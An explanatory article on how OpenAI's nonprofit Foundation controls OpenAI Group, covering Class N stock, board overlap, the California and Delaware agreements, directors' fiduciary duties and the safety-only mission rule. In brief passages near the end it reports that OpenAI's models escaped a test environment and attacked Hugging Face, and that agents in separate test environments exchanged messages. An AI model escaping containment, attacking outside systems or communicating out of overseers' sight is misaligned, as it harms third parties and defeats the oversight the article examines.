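# How nonprofit boards govern frontier AI companies

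## What it means for a nonprofit to control a company

A nonprofit controls a company when it has the legal right to choose the company's directors, the people who oversee the business. The nonprofit itself has no owners and must serve a stated purpose. The best-known case in artificial intelligence is OpenAI, maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. A charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds and sells OpenAI's products. At Anthropic, a rival, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trustees therefore have no direct shareholding to protect when they choose directors, whereas the OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI Group.

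### Owners, votes and purposes

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders. They elect a board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business. Shareholders who dislike the results can vote for other directors or sell their shares.

A nonprofit corporation also has a board, but it has no shareholders. It may charge for its services, pay salaries and build up savings, but it may not pay dividends, and its board must use its assets for the purpose written in its founding documents. When a board seat falls vacant, the remaining directors usually fill it. Such a board could drift far from its purpose, and no one inside the organization would have the power to vote it out.

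The law partly makes up for this by having a public official oversee the nonprofit. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and in Delaware the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, represents the people a charity exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those people as "all of humanity", who cannot as a group give the attorney general instructions.

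A nonprofit can own all or part of a company. A company that another organization controls is called a subsidiary, and control normally means having enough votes to choose the subsidiary's directors. The parent organization chooses the directors, who choose the chief executive, who directs the staff. The parent therefore influences the company indirectly and does not run it from day to day.

A share of stock usually carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two by issuing classes of stock with different rights, as OpenAI Group has done. When the company took its present form in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If each share had carried one vote, the other holders could have outvoted the Foundation by nearly three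 to one. But the Foundation also has special shares, called Class N stock, that let it appoint all the directors and replace them at any time, while Microsoft appoints none despite its slightly larger stake.

OpenAI Group is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. PBC status does not itself give a charity control of the company. Anthropic, for example, is a PBC that no charity controls.

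Public benefit corporation (PBC) status and nonprofit control are different arrangements, but they are easy to confuse because OpenAI adopted its present version of both on the same day. In a PBC whose investors elect the board, the investors judge whether the directors have balanced profit and public benefit fairly, even though they gain when the directors favor profit. If a charity elects the board instead, the charity makes that judgment.

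### OpenAI's three structures

In December 2015 OpenAI was a charity with no company to control. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk. The founders argued for the nonprofit form because they wanted no investors, so that their research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as OpenAI (2015) put it in the founding announcement.

OpenAI's founders reasoned that nobody could predict when AI would match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that it might then do enormous good or enormous damage, depending on how people built and used it. They thought the world would therefore need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, which would be hard for an institution that owed its backers a return. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share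 any patents with the world. Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and several others together pledged $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

That plan lasted a little over three years. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, and explained that it had decided to grow much faster than it first intended. Its researchers had found that the most dramatic AI systems combined better algorithms with the most computing power. Keeping up would take billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. A charity has no shares to sell to investors or to offer engineers who are also considering startups.

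The "LP" stands for limited partnership, a business run by a general partner. The limited partners contribute money or work and receive a share of the proceeds, but they don't manage the business. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company because each limited partner's return had a ceiling (100 times the investment for the first investors), and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit.

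OpenAI tried to establish the nonprofit's priority in its legal agreements. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake, and the documents opened with this notice in a large purple box. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, OpenAI LP, at once. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission. These were serious precautions, but four of the eight directors had ties to the partnership from the beginning. Three, including Altman, worked for it, and Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of its first investors.

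The third structure came out of OpenAI's plan, under way by October 2024, to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to reconsider, and in 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The revised restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. It is called the recapitalization because it replaced investors' capped claims with shares and settled how many each party owned. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. Both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

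OpenAI's restructure removed the caps on profit. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, published by Transformer, explains that investors, employees and the Foundation now all hold ordinary stock, which rises and falls in value with the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) valued the Foundation's holding at about $130 billion and announced that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI.

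The Foundation chooses the company's directors and gives away money that comes from owning part of the company. OpenAI presents this combination as an advantage, because the charity can do more good as the business grows. But if the Foundation's board stops a profitable product, it also makes its own charity poorer.

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board governed the partnership directly. Since the recapitalization, the nonprofit and the company have each had a board, and the nonprofit acts on most matters by choosing the company's directors.

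### Why OpenAI wanted investors, and how large it became

OpenAI justified the 2025 change much as it had the 2019 one, by its need for capital. In 2019 it needed billions of dollars. When Altman argued for the PBC, he wrote that serving all of humanity "currently requires hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually require trillions" (quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*). He also wanted a simpler arrangement in which everyone held stock.

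The people who gave these reasons stood to run a much bigger company, so the reasons deserve some suspicion. But the spending has been real, and on a scale that no charity could plausibly fund through donations. Microsoft alone had invested more than $13 billion by the time of the recapitalization, according to The Decoder. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026, more than a hundred times what the founding donors had pledged. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a July report that the company had over $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centers.

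The figures don't establish whether OpenAI's mission required this spending. The argument for bringing in investors depends on a premise, already present in 2015, that OpenAI has to be one of the leading builders of AI to do any good. Someone who thought a charity could serve humanity by studying the technology, or by criticizing those who build it, would see much less need for outside capital and would not have had to work out how to control a company that depends on it.

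In March 2019 OpenAI LP employed around 100 people and had no commercial products. Its first consumer product was ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022, according to CTV News. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to figures from a speech by Altman recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). By late September 2026 the company counted 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

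The staff also grew, though less steeply. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000. But the nonprofit had eight directors when its for-profit arm had around 100 staff, and the Foundation that emerged from the recapitalization also had eight.

A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies that OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion in October 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that investors put in $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion just over a year later. That was the first part of a round with a target of up to $30 billion, and OpenAI had originally hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, which would also give public shareholders a financial stake in the decisions of the Foundation's board.

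### Control in law and control in fact

The Foundation has the formal power to replace the entire board of OpenAI Group at any time. Taylor described the structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today." Transformer was more doubtful. It pointed out that the two boards were virtually identical and said the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Of the Foundation's eight directors, all but the computer scientist Zico Kolter also joined the company's board.

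Both descriptions can be accurate, because Taylor was writing about the rights the Foundation holds and Transformer about the people who would have to use them. A director who sits on both boards and wants the charity to overrule the company has to ask colleagues to reverse decisions they made as members of the company's board.

OpenAI's history is a reason to distinguish legal control of a company from control in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within a week.

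A legal right to control a company gives a nonprofit control in practice only under certain conditions. Directors have to know what the company is doing before they can object to it, and most of what they know comes from the managers they are supposed to oversee. They also have to be willing to act against people they work with. Their decisions then have to survive the reaction of employees who can resign and investors who can withhold further funding. If the directors fail to act, nobody defends the nonprofit's purpose unless someone outside the boardroom has the authority and information to step in. A board may meet some of these conditions but not others, so it might be able to delay a product but not remove the person who wants to release it. Who the directors are matters a great deal at OpenAI, because the Foundation governs the company mainly by choosing them.

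## Electing and removing the company's directors

The Foundation's Class N stock lets it choose OpenAI Group's directors however little of the company it owns. As long as the Foundation owns one Class N share, it has a majority of the votes in any election of directors, according to the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. A majority is normally enough to fill every seat, so the other shareholders cannot elect anyone the Foundation opposes. These voting rights are in the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets the rights of each class of stock.

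The table compares the holdings at the recapitalization with an imagined future in which the Foundation has sold most of its ordinary stock to outside investors to pay for its grants.

| | Foundation | Microsoft | Employees and other investors | Who would choose the board at one vote per share | Who chooses it with Class N stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26% | 27% | 47% | Microsoft and the other holders together, by 74 to 26 | The Foundation |
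| After a large sale | 5% | 27% | 68% | Employees and other investors, even without Microsoft | The Foundation |

The Foundation could sell all of its ordinary stock and still control the board, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, and they meant this as a warning to potential buyers of OpenAI's shares. Investors do have reason to worry. The Foundation owns 26% of the stock, so it bears about a quarter of any loss that its own caution causes, but if it owned only 5% it would bear a twentieth and still choose the directors. A smaller stake might be better for the mission, though, because a charity with less money in the company has less reason to allow the release of a risky product.

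The stake can also shrink without a sale. Each time OpenAI Group issues new shares to raise money, the Foundation's percentage falls unless it receives some of them, but its Class N majority stays the same.

The Foundation would lose control of the board only if it gave up its Class N stock. The California memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025) addresses that possibility. In this agreement, dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI accepted conditions and the state agreed not to object to the recapitalization. Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the stock. However, the Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights.

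Special voting stock doesn't require its holder to use it for a charitable purpose. Founders of ordinary companies often keep such stock so that investors can't push them out. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, argues that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Class N stock would chiefly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit extra powers to defend against a takeover by Elon Musk.

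### Six decisions the Foundation can refuse

A majority in board elections would be worth little if the company could rewrite the rules of those elections. Paragraph 7 of the memorandum therefore requires OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's written approval before it does any of the following:

1. amends its corporate governance guidelines;
2. amends Article III of its certificate, which states the mission;
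3. agrees to or completes a sale of material assets or a "deemed liquidation event", a term that in company charters usually covers a merger or takeover that passes control to new owners;
4. issues more Class N stock;
5. creates or issues other stock that can vote on directors, or gives existing stock that vote;
6. changes its certificate or bylaws in a way that does disproportionate harm to the rights of the Class N holder.

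Without the controls on new stock, the company could leave the Foundation in the minority by issuing Class N shares to a friendly investor or creating a class with a thousand votes per share. The ban on harmful changes to the certificate also covers changes made through a merger, because the company could otherwise merge with a shell company whose certificate gave the Foundation no special vote.

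As an exception to the control on voting stock, OpenAI Group may authorize more Class B stock, and may issue it to pay for acquisitions, without the Foundation's approval. Class B stock presumably carries a vote on directors, since the exception would otherwise be pointless. The exception seems harmless as long as the certificate guarantees the Class N holder a majority no matter how many other shares exist.

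All six approval rights are vetoes. The Foundation can refuse a merger, but paragraph 7 gives it no power to set a research budget, cancel a data center contract or tell the company which products to build. Under the 2019 structure the nonprofit's board could make such decisions itself, and Not For Private Gain calls the change "a significant downgrade". On most business questions the Foundation now has to rely on the directors it has chosen. (Safety is different, because a committee of the Foundation's board has its own power to halt a model's release.)

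In a September compliance review, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that OpenAI Group had taken any of the six actions without approval, and knew of no amendment to the certificate since the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain could not check what the Foundation had approved in private. It asked the Foundation to publish any approvals that the planned share sale requires, and asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will survive the sale.

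### Who can remove a director

Paragraph 2 of the memorandum gives the Foundation's board "the sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It also gives the board "the power and authority" to remove them, but without the word "sole". Delaware's conditions make the same distinction.

Fried and Reiter report that Article V of the company's certificate also lets shareholders other than the Foundation remove directors. They need two-thirds of the voting power of the shares the Foundation doesn't hold, and they can remove no more than a third of a full board in any 12-month period.

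If each of those shares has one vote, Microsoft's 27% stake in October 2025 gave it about 36% of the votes held outside the Foundation. That is more than a third, so the other investors and employees could not remove a director without Microsoft's support. If the Foundation sold down to 5% and Microsoft kept its 27%, Microsoft's share of those votes would drop to about 28%. The other investors and employees could then remove a director over its objection, but only if nearly all of them agreed.

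Not For Private Gain gives a slightly different threshold, two-thirds of the company's shareholders, and counts the Foundation's 26% as an obstacle to anyone attempting a removal. Under that threshold, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of their own shares to succeed. Fried and Reiter's description is more exact about which shares count and is probably more reliable. Under either description, the other shareholders would find it hard to remove a director, while the Foundation can do it by a vote of its own board.

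Even if shareholders won such a vote, the Foundation would choose the replacement. On a board of nine, shareholders could remove three directors in a year. If those three also sat on the Foundation's board, they would keep their seats there and could vote on their own successors.

Not For Private Gain nevertheless objects to the arrangement, because investors could use it against directors who seem too concerned with the mission. Fried and Reiter make the opposite complaint, calling the Foundation's directors "fully insulated" and warning that people who answer to no one may harm both investors and the mission. They compare OpenAI with Anthropic, where a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the trustees' power altogether. OpenAI's investors can put pressure on individual directors, which might influence someone who wants to stay on the board, but they can't end the Foundation's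 control of the board.

The right to replace directors could also decide a dispute over the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) cites court documents showing that two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors must now agree to dismiss Altman, but the Foundation can replace those directors.

### Who chooses the Foundation's board

The Foundation's directors, who hold these powers, choose their own colleagues and successors. Investors, OpenAI's staff and the public that the charity exists to serve have no vote. The attorneys general of California and Delaware don't appoint anyone either, but they could in principle go to court if the Foundation appointed company directors who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them.

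By October 2026 the Foundation's board had eleven members. Nine were dual directors, who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group:

- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards
- Sam Altman, the company's chief executive
- Adam D'Angelo
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Adebayo Ogunlesi
- Nicole Seligman
- David Vélez
- Robin Vince

The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board. They attend the company's board meetings as observers and can't vote there.

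The agreements with the states require at least two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. Paragraph 10 of the California memorandum keeps the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, currently Kolter, off the company's board. Paragraph 14 gave the Foundation a year from the recapitalization to have at least one more such director. OpenAI originally said an existing director would leave the company's board to meet this requirement, but the Foundation added a new director instead.

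First, though, it added two dual directors, Vélez and Vince. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, the largest digital bank in Latin America. Vince runs the financial services company BNY and spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where his posts included chief risk officer. Quartz (2026) reported their appointments in July 2026 as part of OpenAI's approach to a possible stock market listing. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor said that "their experience will be invaluable as OpenAI serves more businesses". Taylor's reason is mostly an argument for putting them on the company's board, though the announcement also mentioned their philanthropy. Both men's businesses are OpenAI customers and, as Not For Private Gain noted, prominent enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website. After their arrival, nine of the Foundation's ten directors sat on both boards, compared with seven of eight at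 the recapitalization.

Christiano joined on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded a nonprofit that studies it. He also advises the US government's center for AI testing and standards, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. The OpenAI Foundation put him on the Safety and Security Committee and said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

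*OpenAI Report Card*, a website published a year after the California agreement, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that it was a public relations move. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The timing gives that suggestion some support but doesn't settle the motive, since a board that took the incident seriously might well have recruited an alignment researcher too.

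Paragraph 14 is also oddly worded. It required "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board ("NFP" is the memorandum's abbreviation for the nonprofit). If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano would not count. Delaware's version simply requires two directors who stay off the company's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met California's requirement.

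### Should the same people sit on both boards?

Critics first point to the number of votes needed to replace a company director. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, six of its eleven members must agree, so Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four directors who sit on both boards. Those four might have supported the decision in dispute. The Foundation's approval rights over mergers and large sales have the same weakness, because most of the people deciding will already have considered the deal at the company.

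Directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards owe duties to each organization, and the critics doubt that even conscientious people can keep the two roles apart. The California memorandum addresses this with annual training from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to hire and fire these directors would be "effectively meaningless" if they came to put the company first.

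Several directors' business interests add to the concern. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman and D'Angelo own stakes in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California agreement. The site values Altman's personal stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total.

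Paragraph 15 of the memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but this does little to limit the overlap between the two boards. An independent director must not be an employee or manager and must have no interest that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company. A person can therefore count as independent of management while sitting on both boards and running a business that buys OpenAI's products.

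OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. One practical advantage is that directors who attend the company's board meetings hear about a new model or a large contract while the company is still deciding what to do. A separate charity board that meets a few times a year might learn too late to object. But directors don't need a vote at the company to get this information. Kolter has the right to attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and to receive the papers its directors regularly receive.

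The two organizations also have the same mission, so it would be strange to design their boards as opponents. If the boards were entirely separate, they might interpret the mission differently and give managers conflicting instructions. A lasting deadlock is unlikely because the Foundation could replace the company's directors. The greater danger is that an open fight would frighten staff and investors before the Foundation won.

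Fried and Reiter's analysis suggests what may be a better argument for overlap, although they don't make that argument. Because the Foundation's directors also run the company's board, they still exercise nearly all the control themselves, much as the nonprofit's board did under the 2019 structure. With separate boards, the charity would depend on appointees and could only correct them afterwards. Someone who trusts the nine dual directors to put the mission first might prefer that they take part in the company's decisions.

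That argument depends heavily on trusting the nine people concerned, and the agreements offer little protection if that trust is misplaced. They set a minimum number of separate directors, not a minimum proportion, so the Foundation could add more dual directors and reduce Kolter and Christiano's share of the vote further. It could also appoint more people who serve only the charity, and give them observer seats so that they knew as much as the dual directors.

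## What directors owe, and to whom

Every director owes fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose, and not for oneself. Because of these duties, nobody has to rely entirely on the good character of the nine directors who sit on both boards. The nine owe one set of duties to the Foundation and another to OpenAI Group. The two sets largely overlap, but on ordinary business directors may give weight to stockholders' profit only when acting for OpenAI Group.

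### Care, loyalty and purpose

Lawyers usually divide directors' duties into care and loyalty, as in Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023). Care is about how directors reach a decision. Before voting, they must learn the important facts they can reasonably obtain. Loyalty is about whom they act for. A director who profits from the organization's confidential information is disloyal even if the organization loses nothing.

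Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must use this care and loyalty to serve the stockholders' long-term financial interest. They may treat staff generously or give money to local schools, but only to further that interest. Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law (*§ 365. Duties of directors*, 2024) instead requires directors of a PBC to balance the stockholders' financial interest against the company's public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects.

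A charity's directors have no stockholders to consider. In paragraph 5 of its memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its "public beneficiaries" and the mission, and that they must act in support of the mission.

| Board | What directors must pursue | How stockholders' profit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Long-term value for stockholders | It is the goal |
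| OpenAI Group, on most matters | A balance of three interests | As one of the three |
| OpenAI Group, on safety and security | The mission | Directors may not consider it |
| The Foundation | The mission | It doesn't, although directors must protect the charity's own assets, which include OpenAI stock |

The two boards also differ in whom they answer to. Under section 365(b), a PBC's directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, a rule already in the Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2018). So although OpenAI Group's directors must take humanity's interests into account, a member of the public can't sue them for giving those interests too little weight. When the same people act as the Foundation's board, they owe a duty to the public, which the state attorneys general can enforce.

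### How a court judges a decision

Directors seldom lose in court merely because a decision turned out badly. Delaware law sets a standard for how directors should act, but judges review their decisions under a test that is usually easier to meet. Which test applies depends mainly on whether the directors had a conflict of interest, as Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains.

If most of the board is independent and has no personal interest in the matter, the judge applies the business judgment rule and defers to the directors. Carelessness then counts against them only if it amounts to gross negligence, which in Delaware is close to recklessness. If most of the board has an actual conflict, the judge applies a much stricter test, entire fairness, under which the directors must prove that both the price and the way they reached it were fair. Under an intermediate test, enhanced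 scrutiny, the judge asks whether the directors acted reasonably. This test covers situations such as the sale of a company, in which even honest directors may be tempted to favor themselves.

Section 365(b) gives PBC directors extra protection. A decision that involves balancing satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if they were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would have approved it. That exception is narrow; Delaware courts have said that a similar standard is met only if the company got literally nothing for what it gave.

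A recent case shows how much this protects directors. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in January 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would let them turn their existing loans into stock, raising their share of the company from about a quarter to nearly 85%. Investors who together held more than half of the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three disinterested directors approved the deal without one, and some of the stockholders sued. The judge dismissed the case in July 2026 (Cook, 2026, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*).

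The stockholders had argued that the committee never balanced anything. Cook replied that they had to provide facts suggesting this, and that they could have asked for the company's internal records before suing. Their complaint dealt only with the search for a better offer, which concerns one of the three interests. So the committee won without having to show whether or how it had weighed the students' interests. OpenAI Group's directors could expect similar treatment in a dispute over a commercial decision. The duty to balance will probably restrain them only as far as they take it seriously.

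The ruling also gives PBC directors more freedom when they sell control of the company. Directors of an ordinary company must then seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors don't have this duty, though he left open whether judges should still review such a sale for reasonableness. OpenAI Group's board could therefore choose a careful buyer over a higher bidder, if the Foundation approved the sale. Fried and Reiter likewise conclude that any duties OpenAI's directors owe to investors don't prevent them from putting the mission ahead of profit. The law lets directors be very cautious but rarely requires it in ordinary business decisions.

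Directors can also breach their duties without deciding anything. Delaware's duty to monitor dates from a 1996 ruling about the health care company Caremark. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Courts treat a breach of this duty as disloyalty, so directors may have to pay damages even if the company's certificate of incorporation exempts them from damages for carelessness, as many do. Most such suits fail because the plaintiff has to show bad faith. But in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety.

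The board of an AI developer would be in a similar position if it had no way of learning that a model was behaving dangerously. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, so a dispute there would more likely be about what the committee heard. In May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, one of its teams noticed that AI agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the models. If employees misjudged a warning and never passed it on, the directors probably committed no breach, but the case against them would be much stronger if they had known and done nothing.

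### How these rules apply to a charity

Most of this law grew out of disputes between companies and their investors. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (Walsh, 1991), the Delaware Supreme Court decided how far the law applies to a charity.

The case concerned the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a family charity. Its president, Fred Kirby, also chaired Alleghany, the company whose stock made up 80% of the charity's assets. Tax law gave the charity a strong reason to dispose of most of that stock, and in 1985 it exchanged its shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the charity's directors personally held large blocks of Alleghany stock. Alleghany's investment bank asked for a discount and the charity's lawyer asked for a premium, and after several weeks they settled on market prices. The charity never hired its own bank to judge whether the deal was fair.

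Delaware's attorney general challenged the exchange. He also joined Fred's three siblings in a separate complaint about control of the charity, because Fred had secretly made his wife and children members and then used their votes to replace his siblings on the board.

The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which bars trustees from almost all deals in which they have an interest. Walsh refused, because the founder had chosen to set up a corporation, which comes with more flexible rules. Judges therefore can't second-guess "the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by a charity's directors. But Walsh added that those in control have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". If they do something that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, they exceed the charity's powers.

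Fred won on both points. His siblings had lost their seats, but the charity had lost no money and Fred had made none. Every director had an interest in the exchange of shares, so the court reviewed it for entire fairness and found it fair.

Walsh's test works better for judging a director who loots a charity than one who takes a risk on a new technology. Two people may agree on all the evidence about a model and still disagree about whether its threat to humanity is palpable or remote. A court that can't second-guess the wisdom of a decision would probably defer to directors who had studied the question and reached a defensible answer. The Foundation's directors have a stricter purpose than a PBC's directors, but they may have nearly as much freedom to decide how to serve it.

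*Oberly* sets a stricter standard for deals between a charity and a company with the same directors. Fred had stayed away from Alleghany's vote on the exchange, but Walsh considered this irrelevant because Fred had still voted as a director of the charity. An OpenAI director who abstained on the company's board and then voted on the Foundation's would face the same objection. Walsh said a deal could avoid full review if independent directors approved it. If OpenAI Group offered to buy back the Foundation's stock, Kolter and Christiano could form a committee to consider the offer. They hold only two of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board, but their approval could determine whether a judge deferred to the decision or examined every part of the deal.

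### The mission-only rule

OpenAI Group's certificate contains an exception to the ordinary duties of a PBC's directors. Under paragraph 8 of the California memorandum, the company's directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", and not the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice obtained the same commitment. Paragraph 8 links the clause to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which puts the board in charge of a company but allows the certificate to provide otherwise.

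The exception preserves part of a broader rule. Before the recapitalization, the for-profit arm's operating agreement put the mission first in all decisions, as Not For Private Gain explained while opposing the change. The group considers the mission-only rule the most important concession the states won, but regrets that it doesn't explicitly cover other decisions, such as those about lobbying, where commercial interests might conflict with the mission.

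Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as a safety or security issue, which the memorandum does not fully define. The category includes everything the members of the Safety and Security Committee do or decide in that role, so the committee can presumably bring a matter under the rule by taking it up. The word "including" in paragraph 8 implies that other matters qualify too. For these, the company's managers decide how to present a proposal, and the directors decide whether to treat it as a safety issue. An attorney general could later dispute the directors' decision, but would first have to find out about it.

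A decision to release a model that might help someone make a weapon plainly falls under the rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a Pentagon contract, the budget for safety research or a launch date that shortens testing, because each could reach the board as a business question. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the contract that gives the committee its approval right, because the company had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". Until OpenAI explains this, directors who want to weigh profit have an incentive to interpret the phrase narrowly.

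### A profitable launch with an unresolved risk

Suppose OpenAI Group's managers want to release a model they expect to bring in $3 billion in its first year. In testing, the model has sometimes helped users find flaws in the software that runs power stations. The engineers think they can fix this in three months, but a rival will probably have released a similar model by then. A dual director with no personal stake in the outcome has to vote on the launch as a member of the company's board.

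Under the ordinary duties of a PBC director, she must find out how serious the flaw is and weigh the stockholders' gain, the people a blackout would hurt, and the mission. She may conclude that the danger is small and $3 billion is a lot of money, and vote to launch. If a stockholder sued her, the judge would ask whether she was informed and disinterested and whether any sensible person could have agreed with her. She would almost certainly win, and she would also win if she had voted to wait and a stockholder sued over the lost revenue.

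Under the mission-only rule, she must ignore the stockholders' $3 billion. Suppose she thinks the model is only slightly more useful to the public than the one already on sale. She then has to decide whether that small benefit justifies a risk to the power supply, and if she thinks it doesn't, she must vote to wait. The rule changes her vote in this case because profit was the only strong reason to launch.

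It doesn't forbid the launch in every case. If she believes that electricity companies would use the model to find and repair their own flaws before attackers could exploit them, she may support the launch, because that reason concerns the mission.

She might also reason that OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful rivals to fulfil its mission, and needs the $3 billion to do so. This argument is harder to assess. Directors of ordinary companies may consider other people's interests as a means to profit, so perhaps OpenAI Group's directors may consider profit as a means to the mission. A strict reader would answer that the ban on considering stockholders' financial interests has no exception for money that also helps the mission. Directors could also make the same argument for nearly any profitable product, and if it were always accepted, the rule would have very little effect. A court would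 probably want evidence that this revenue mattered to the mission.

A director's legal protection may also be weaker on safety issues. Section 365(b) protects decisions that involve balancing, and she isn't supposed to balance when safety is at issue. If she knowingly considered the stockholders' gain, she would be violating the company's certificate, and a judge has less reason to defer to that than to an honest mistake about risk. But a plaintiff would have to prove what she was thinking. Minutes that recorded only reasons about the mission would make that difficult, whether or not those were her real reasons.

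If the launch then comes before the Foundation's board, the same director is also barred from considering other investors' profits there. However, *Oberly* requires her to protect the charity's assets, and the Foundation could bear more than a quarter of any fall in the company's value. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and might influence decisions about releasing models.

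### Which text fixes the mission

To consider only the mission, a director has to know what it is. In paragraph 3 of the memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the company's mission would be identical to the Foundation's, as codified in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. The certificate, rather than a website or tax return, therefore legally defines the mission.

OpenAI has changed the wording of its purpose since it was founded. Its original certificate, filed with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), described the purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and said the technology "will benefit the public". The certificate also said that OpenAI would seek to make the technology open source "when applicable" and that OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person". By April 2025 the purpose was "to ensure that artificial general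 intelligence benefits all of humanity", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Delaware's attorney general has described this mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology.

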